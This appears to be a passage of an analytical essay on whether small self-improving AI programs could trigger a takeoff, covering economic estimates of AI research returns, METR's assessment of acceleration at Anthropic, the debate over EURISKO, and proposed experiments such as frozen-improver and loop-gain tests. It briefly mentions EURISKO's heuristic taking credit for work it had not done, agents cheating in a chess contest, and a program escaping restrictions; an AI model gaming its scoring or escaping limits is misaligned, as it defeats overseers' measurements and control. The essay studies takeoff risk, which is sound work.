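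The systems in the table partly support both men. None of the small loops took off, as Hanson would have expected, and the most successful recent ones rely on a language model that has learned many small insights from other people's code. But DGM did better when the agents that made the edits could improve, so Yudkowsky was right that changing the improver can matter. Neither man's argument gives much reason to expect a takeoff from random mutation.

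### Estimates for AI research

Economists have since tried to measure whether AI research could accelerate without more hardware or people. They often use the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

If AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers do twice as much of it. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If r is above one, each doubling of effort makes possible more than another doubling, so progress accelerates. Progress slows if r is below one, because each round then supports less research than the next round needs.

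Eth and Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that these feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Their argument assumes full automation, which no small search has achieved.

The main objection, raised by researchers at Epoch AI, is that if insight and experiments are complements, meaning each is of limited use without the other, acceleration can last only until computing power runs short. They knew of no good estimate of how soon that would happen.

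Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* illustrates this with a standard economic formula. When experiments and research labor have equal weight, the pace of progress is

(0.5E^(−0.2) + 0.5L^(−0.2))^(−5)

E is the computing power available for experiments and L is the amount of labor, and both start at 1. If labor becomes unlimited while E stays at 1, the labor term disappears, which leaves 0.5^(−5), or 32. Even unlimited numbers of brilliant AI researchers could therefore speed up progress only about 30-fold, though a takeoff could still happen well below that limit.

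Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well labor can replace computing power. They looked at how the balance between staff and computing changed at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to wages. From this they estimated the elasticity of substitution. More labor can make up for a shortage of computing if the elasticity is above one, but the shortage eventually limits progress if it is below one.

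The first model estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing at 2.58, which would make an explosion possible. The second model, which counts experiments near the size of the largest current models, gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labor is useless without more experiments. Computing became cheaper, but the largest models grew so fast that each experiment near their size became more expensive.

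The analysis is based on 27 yearly observations of four companies and assumes that research computing was always a third of training computing. Whitfill and Wu warned that both estimates could be wrong if that ratio had changed much over time.

Better software might remove the bottleneck by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If an improvement doubles both the number of experiments and the amount of AI labor, neither limits the other. This doesn't happen in the second model, because better software also makes the largest models more powerful, and an experiment near their level still takes the same share of the hardware. A small search can avoid this problem by using tests that stay the same size, such as circle packing, but it may find changes that don't help larger systems.

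Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, adds a second requirement. AI has to do its existing research tasks more efficiently and also learn to do new ones. Otherwise, the tasks that only people can do will limit overall progress. He points out that standard models assume enough beginners can replace any expert, which he finds implausible in AI research.

Tadepalli estimated returns of 1.07 for more efficient work and 3.45 for new abilities. Both must exceed one for an explosion, but their uncertainty ranges, 0.45 to 2.52 and 0.60 to 8.22, extend below one. An explosion occurred in 49 percent of his simulations. His model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so it may overestimate the chance of an explosion in a search on fixed hardware.

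*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* measures AI capabilities with Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. It estimates that a one-point gain on the index must make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. Since the launch of coding agents, the estimated productivity increase from a one-point gain has been about 9 percent, though it is probably rising.

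These figures depend on how fast algorithms have improved, which is uncertain. That paper lists two estimates of the improvement across all stages of development, 3.5 times and 10 times a year. If research effort grew equally fast in both cases, the higher estimate would make r about 1.8 times as large, raising it from 0.6 to 1.1, for example. Ho and Whitfill concluded in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data and assumptions were shakier than most people realized, and that experiments would be the best way to improve the evidence.

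### Acceleration at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

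The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies gave 1.4.

If AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, as METR tentatively estimated, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. Tadepalli's lower estimate of AI's share would put that figure above 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

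Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) worked backward from METR's figure to estimate how much AI had sped up the company's researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capabilities depend on both algorithms and training computation, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labor and experiments contribute equally to better algorithms, labor has to increase by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Cotra suggested about tenfold, to allow for ideas having since become harder to find. This is close to the 12-fold speedup that Anthropic's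 staff had informally reported. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The evidence is strong enough to conclude that AI can already contribute substantially to its own improvement. It is much weaker evidence about a small program, which would lack some of the inputs to Anthropic's loop. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause, but Anthropic could still add hardware and staff. Progress that speeds up while these inputs grow might slow if they stayed fixed. In Cotra's account, AI's contribution has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace, since human labor grows no faster than before.

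People also still do essential work in the loop. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers saw early signs that this might change. To improve itself unaided, a small program would need that ability.

Anthropic can also use a discovery to train a new frontier model that is better at finding improvements, which a hobbyist can't afford to do. When a large company releases a better model, small searches that use it may suddenly improve, but that gain comes from the company's loop.

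## What evidence would settle a claim of takeoff

METR could estimate how much Anthropic had accelerated because the company had years of measurements. Such records rarely exist for small self-improving programs, so people have often argued about them by guessing how likely each one was to take off, and the best-known guess is 5 percent.

### The 5 percent estimate

The 5 percent figure comes from *Making HAL Your Pal*, a Wired News profile of Yudkowsky (McCullagh, 2001). According to the profile, when a researcher started a program he hoped would be "AI-like", Yudkowsky said there was a 5 percent chance that the Singularity was about to happen. The article defines the Singularity as a point at which progress becomes too fast for anyone to usefully predict what comes next. It does not name the researcher or the program, or give a date.

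Later commenters took the program to be EURISKO, probably correctly. In late 1999, Yudkowsky's *EURISKO article obtained* had called it "the current record holder in seed AI", a title he thought it had held since 1982. The article mentions only one other program in this connection, Webmind, and treats it as a separate case.

But if the program was EURISKO, the article's wording is misleading, because it sounds as if Yudkowsky made a forecast when the program started. He was 21 in April 2001, so Lenat began work on EURISKO about three years before Yudkowsky was born. Yudkowsky must have been saying, long afterward, what odds a person should have given at the time.

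Yudkowsky wrote to McCullagh on the day the article appeared. In the excerpts McCullagh published as *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines* (Yudkowsky, 2001), Yudkowsky complains that the article had too much about his life and too little about his ideas. The 5 percent figure does not appear in the excerpts.

### The argument over rebuilding EURISKO

*Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed an open-source version of the program. The post called it "laughable" that nobody had reproduced such a famous result in almost 30 years. It suggested that EURISKO might have been like Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from people. One commenter suspected something closer to the Mechanical Turk, a chess machine with a person hidden inside. Another was astonished that researchers and textbook writers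 had taken Lenat's word for the results.

Yudkowsky opposed the project. He thought EURISKO's approach led toward general AI but not toward reliably safe AI, and he was glad that Lenat had not released the code. When asked whether an interesting result could really be so close to a disaster, he replied that any self-modifying program even "marginally cooler" than earlier ones had a noticeable chance of going badly wrong. He did not know how many harmless successes would come before a dangerous one.

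He called EURISKO a first step on a path of improvised self-modification, in which people keep whatever works without a precise theory of why it works. He did not say that EURISKO was close to takeoff.

One critic thought the field was at too early a stage to cause alarm, citing a respected 2005 machine-learning paper whose test was a simulated monkey in a five-by-five playroom. Another commenter replied that performance might be a poor guide to how far away a breakthrough was, because humans can do far more than apes with very similar brains. Nobody in the exchange had a measurement of how close any program was to improving itself without help.

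Another proposal was to limit a self-modifying program to mathematics, let it output only proofs and reset it after every run. Critics replied that other people could adapt the method to less restricted problems, and that the program might escape its restrictions. A simple checker can verify a proof, so the program could not raise its score by taking credit for work it had not done, as EURISKO's heuristic H59 did. But each reset would end the self-improvement loop, so researchers could measure progress only within a run.

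One participant worried about the opposite risk, that warnings like Yudkowsky's might discourage talented people from building advanced software that civilization needed to survive. Someone suggested in reply that a 1 in 10,000 chance of either disaster was enough reason to ask whether anyone was looking into it.

### Hindsight and critical mass

In 2014, participants in another online discussion argued about whether 5 percent had been a reasonable estimate for EURISKO. One thought it was far too high. EURISKO had come nowhere near takeoff, and neither had later projects such as Cyc, Lenat's large collection of common-sense knowledge, despite decades of work and much faster computers.

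Another participant answered with an analogy. Suppose you know how an atomic bomb works but not how much uranium it needs, and someone is about to push two fist-sized lumps together. You might reasonably put the chance of an explosion at 50 percent. If the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, turns out to be ten times as large, your estimate was still reasonable given what you knew.

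The analogy used uranium-238, but a third participant pointed out that no amount of it will explode this way. A bomb needs uranium-235. The mistake is relevant to EURISKO because a program can also fail from having too little of the right ingredient or from having the wrong one. More computing power could fix only the first problem.

In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls made a similar estimate, concluding that the critical mass of uranium-235 could be as small as 0.6 kilograms. Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate*, calls this a gross underestimate. They had to guess how readily fast neutrons split the nucleus, and their guess was far too high, though Pearson argues that it was not unreasonable at the time. Physicists could correct the estimate by measuring that one quantity, without building a bomb.

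The critic of the 5 percent figure tried to avoid hindsight by making a new forecast of at most a 0.2 percent chance of general AI or a takeoff in the next two years. Neither happened, but someone who forecast 5 percent would also have given a 95 percent chance of that outcome, so it barely favors one forecast over the other.

The same critic had a better argument, based on evidence about the program itself. The critic said EURISKO's weak hardware and limited heuristics should have made people doubtful from the start. The reply was that EURISKO could modify itself, and nobody then knew how much this would matter.

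### What a string of failures can show

Suppose 20 independent projects each had a 5 percent chance of takeoff. The chance that all would fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. If each had a 0.1 percent chance, the chance that all would fail is 0.999²⁰, or about 98 percent. Twenty failures therefore favor the 0.1 percent estimate by about 2.7 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should then be about 73 percent confident in the lower one.

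It would take 60 failures to favor the lower figure by 20 to 1. The LessWrong commenter thought a risk of 1 in 10,000 was worth asking about. Ruling out that risk with 95 percent confidence would take about 30,000 failures in a row, and there will probably never be that many comparable projects.

Even these calculations overstate the evidence from the count, because the projects were not independent. Many ran on similar hardware and may have lacked the same ingredient. In the extreme case, a 5 percent chance of takeoff would mean a 5 percent chance that the approach works and every project takes off, and a 95 percent chance that none does. One failure would then be as much evidence as twenty, and all the failures together would favor the lower figure by only 1.05 to 1.

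A simple count also hides large differences between failures. Perry's solver stopped after two or three rounds, while DGM was still finding better agents when its run ended. Loop gain would distinguish between them. In 1942, as Enrico Fermi's team added uranium and graphite to the first nuclear reactor, they similarly measured how strongly it multiplied neutrons and used this to predict when the chain reaction would sustain itself.

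### Mahoney's minimal model

One way to get such measurements is to build the simplest system that can improve itself. In *Is there a model for RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), Mahoney (June 2008) asked members of the SL4 mailing list for such a system, a simulation in which agents made themselves more intelligent. The simulation could not use random changes and an outside fitness function, or give the agents outside information about how to improve.

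Mahoney argued that if recursive self-improvement was possible, simple agents in a simple world should be able to do it, at least up to the limits of the simulation. If nobody could build even such agents, he saw little reason to believe that people were about to achieve it on a larger scale.

He listed arguments on both sides. In favor, he estimated that human genes contain about 10⁷ bits and that a brain can learn about 10⁹, so people should have enough capacity to understand their own design. Against, he wrote that no program can output another with greater algorithmic complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a given output). He also argued that an agent that could reliably make or test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent.

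The arguments against rapid self-improvement are weaker than they look. A program can become much more capable without a longer description. AlphaGo Zero, for example, improved at Go by playing against itself. Testing an ability can also be far easier than having it. Even a poor chess player can see who won a game.

Stuart Armstrong replied with a model that he admitted was crude. He thought people already had self-improvement in very simple agents and approximate ways to measure intelligence above the human level. In his view, they still lacked evidence that self-improvement could work at or above that level, and could get it only by trying.

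Mahoney was not satisfied, because agents that began with an artificial handicap could only get back to the level they would have had without it. He wrote that a process counts as self-improvement only if each parent itself determines whether its child is better.

He then proposed some models of his own and found problems with each. In one, an agent makes a randomly altered copy of itself, the two play chess, and the loser dies. But a copy that lost its queen might cheat by killing its opponent, and if the agents solved chess, they could improve no further.

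Factoring larger and larger numbers would avoid that limit. Mahoney objected that people suspected factoring was hard only because so many had failed to find a fast method. An agent that succeeded would therefore show only that it was slightly better than those people. In his last model, agents invented puzzles whose solutions were easy to check. He expected most altered copies to be worse than their parents, and the contest to be too unreliable to correct for this.

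That last problem affects any search that tests each candidate only briefly. The objection about factoring matters less, because researchers can measure loop gain on problems that aren't provably hard, as long as those problems still leave room for improvement. They need to know how much better each version is than the one before when both use the same amount of compute.

Mahoney's conditions are also stricter than a takeoff requires, because a program could take off with a human-written fitness function. DGM fails his conditions because it selects agents by their benchmark scores. ELITE comes closer, since its agent reads the altered copies' code and selects which changes to combine, but its language model brings in much outside knowledge. If somebody built Mahoney's minimal model and its loop gain stayed above one, that would show that sustained acceleration is possible in some program,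 but not how likely it is in programs that do useful work.

### Six tests

A claim of takeoff combines five claims: the search itself produces the gains, the improver gets better, the gains grow, they are general, and people are not supplying them. No single experiment tests all five.

| Test | Set-up | Result that supports the claim | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search at equal cost | Make candidates that do not build on earlier ones | The full search does better | Random search does as well |
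| Frozen-improver test | Never update the improver | The self-improving run pulls further and further ahead | The two runs stay level |
| Loop gain over many rounds | Use the same resources in every round | It stays above one | It stays below one, with room left on the test |
| Ten times the compute | Change nothing else | Loop gain rises | Progress stops at about the same point |
| Unfamiliar tasks | Outsiders choose tasks after the run | Most of the gain carries over | The gain disappears |
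| Log of human interventions | Record every correction, restart and purchase | Gains continue without help | Gains mostly follow the interventions |

For a search that uses a language model, the right random-search baseline is to ask the same model for many independent answers. Simple sampling has matched more elaborate systems on several of AlphaEvolve's problems, so a good result from an elaborate system does not by itself show that its search was responsible. Researchers should count the compute used for failed candidates and testing in both methods.

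The frozen-improver test gives more information if researchers save the improver at several points in the run. Suppose they save it at rounds 0, 20 and 40, then give each version the same starting program and the same budget, with no further changes to the improver. If the three versions gain 4, 6 and 9 points, each gains 50% more than the one before, so the improver is still getting better. If they gain 4, 6 and 6.5 points, it nearly stopped improving after round 20. Because all three versions start with the same problem, the later ones aren't at a disadvantage from working on a program that is already harder to improve. The test in which hyperagents built a mathematics grader worked roughly this way, but it mainly compared the original improver with evolved ones.

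Measuring loop gain takes many rounds because it is hard to estimate from one round to the next. Suppose the true loop gain is 1.1 and an agent's score rises by 2 points in the first round, then by 2.2 points in the second. To distinguish the 0.2-point difference from chance, researchers would have to test each version on about 1.5 million tasks, if scores are near 50 percent and results are independent.

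At a loop gain of 1.1, the gain in the tenth round would be 4.7 points, and comparing it with the first gain would take only about 5,400 tasks per version. A claim based on two or three rounds is therefore very hard to check, but ten rounds would show a clear trend. The agent's score would also have risen by about 32 points, so the test must be difficult enough to leave that much room for improvement.

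Researchers should choose the final agent first and then test it once on unfamiliar tasks. If they try 50 agents on those tasks and report the best, the tasks have become part of the search. The most useful test for an improver is improving an unfamiliar program, because an agent can become better at programming without becoming better at making other agents.

A log shows when people helped, but not how much difference the help made. To find out, researchers could save a copy of the system before each intervention and let the copy continue without it. The log should also include new hardware and any switch to a better language model. Otherwise, readers could mistake gains from a large company's better model for the small program's own progress.

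### EURISKO and DGM compared

EURISKO is the older system about which people have made the strongest claims. DGM is a recent one with unusually good data.

| Test | EURISKO | DGM |
|---|---|---|
| Random search at equal cost | Lenat said random mutation did much worse on simulated animals, but gave no figures | No comparison with independent edits at equal cost |
| Frozen improver | No data | The full system did better, but cost about twice as much |
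| Loop gain | No round-by-round figures; Lenat described a slowdown as subjects ran out | Scores rose over 80 rounds, but with no sign of acceleration |
| Ten times the compute | Chip design used ten times as much as the fleets, but was a different problem | No data |
| Unfamiliar tasks | It won again after the organizers changed the rules | Gains usually carried over, sometimes only slightly |
| Human interventions | A review after about every 12 hours of running | People set the benchmarks and selection rules |

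To judge the 5 percent estimate, people need to know how much EURISKO's changes to itself contributed to its results. Lenat's code is now available, so a researcher could find out by comparing runs with changing heuristics to runs with fixed ones. The original fleet work would probably take a modern processor core about an hour or two, so hundreds of runs of each kind would be feasible.

The hardest part is replacing Lenat's regular reviews. Without them, the experiment would test a different system from the one that won the tournaments. A researcher could run EURISKO three ways: with no reviews, with random deletions at the same rate, and with a reviewer who does not know whether the heuristics are changing or fixed. If only the reviewed runs did well, the reviewer would deserve most of the credit.

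*Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* proposed a baseline that would fit into the same experiment. Ordinary genetic programming would get the same battle simulator and processor time as EURISKO, and the two programs' fleets would fight each other. If the genetic programming fleets won about half the battles, EURISKO's ability to change its heuristics would have added little to its fleet designs. That would not rule out a larger benefit in other subjects.

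For DGM, the most useful missing experiment is a frozen-improver test with equal spending, repeated several times. Polyglot suits this better than SWE-bench because testing an agent on it costs about one-seventieth as much. The lower cost would also make a run with ten times the compute more practical.

If the frozen version fell steadily further behind over a run of 800 rounds, that would strengthen the case for self-improvement. It would support takeoff only if the gains per dollar also grew.

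### Results at different scales

The strongest evidence for takeoff would be a loop gain above one for ten or more rounds on demanding tasks, with a growing lead over a frozen improver and no added hardware or human help. Outside researchers should be able to reproduce the result from a saved copy, and they could confirm the improvement without understanding its cause.

A shorter burst would be much weaker evidence, because it might come from a single repair, like the corrected output format that may have helped the hyperagents' grader. After such a repair, the improver may make a few quick gains that it could not detect before, then slow down again.

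The strongest evidence against takeoff in a particular system would be that its gains fade while the test still leaves plenty of room for improvement, it does no better than a version with a frozen improver, and it stalls at about the same point with ten times the compute. Together, these results would count heavily against the design on computers of that size. They would be weaker evidence about what the same design might do with far more computation.

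Scale matters because a loop can stall simply by testing too few candidates. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 improves the improver. With 100 candidates per round, about nine rounds in ten will find nothing useful, and the program will appear to be stuck. If the same program tests 10,000 candidates per round, it will find about ten improvements each time.

A search method can fail in small runs and still work in larger ones. AutoML-Zero had no self-improvement loop, but its smallest runs all failed while many of its larger ones succeeded. Anyone who had seen only the small runs might have concluded that the method did not work. An advantage found at small scale can also shrink at larger scale, as much of Lion's did on larger language models.

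Researchers can learn more by running the same system at three sizes. Suppose the loop gain is 0.50 at the original size, 0.55 with ten times the compute and 0.60 with 100 times. If it kept rising by 0.05 for each tenfold increase, it would reach 1 only with 100 million times the compute of the largest run. If the three figures were 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the next tenfold increase might be enough. Either trend could change suddenly, for example if a larger program could successfully edit a part of itself that it had previously only damaged.

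To test the claim about small programs, researchers only need to run them with the most compute that still counts as modest. Many of the older programs used so little that a researcher could now run them at thousands of times their original scale within that budget. Discovering that a program took off only with a million times that budget would be important, but a lone programmer could not set off such a takeoff by accident.
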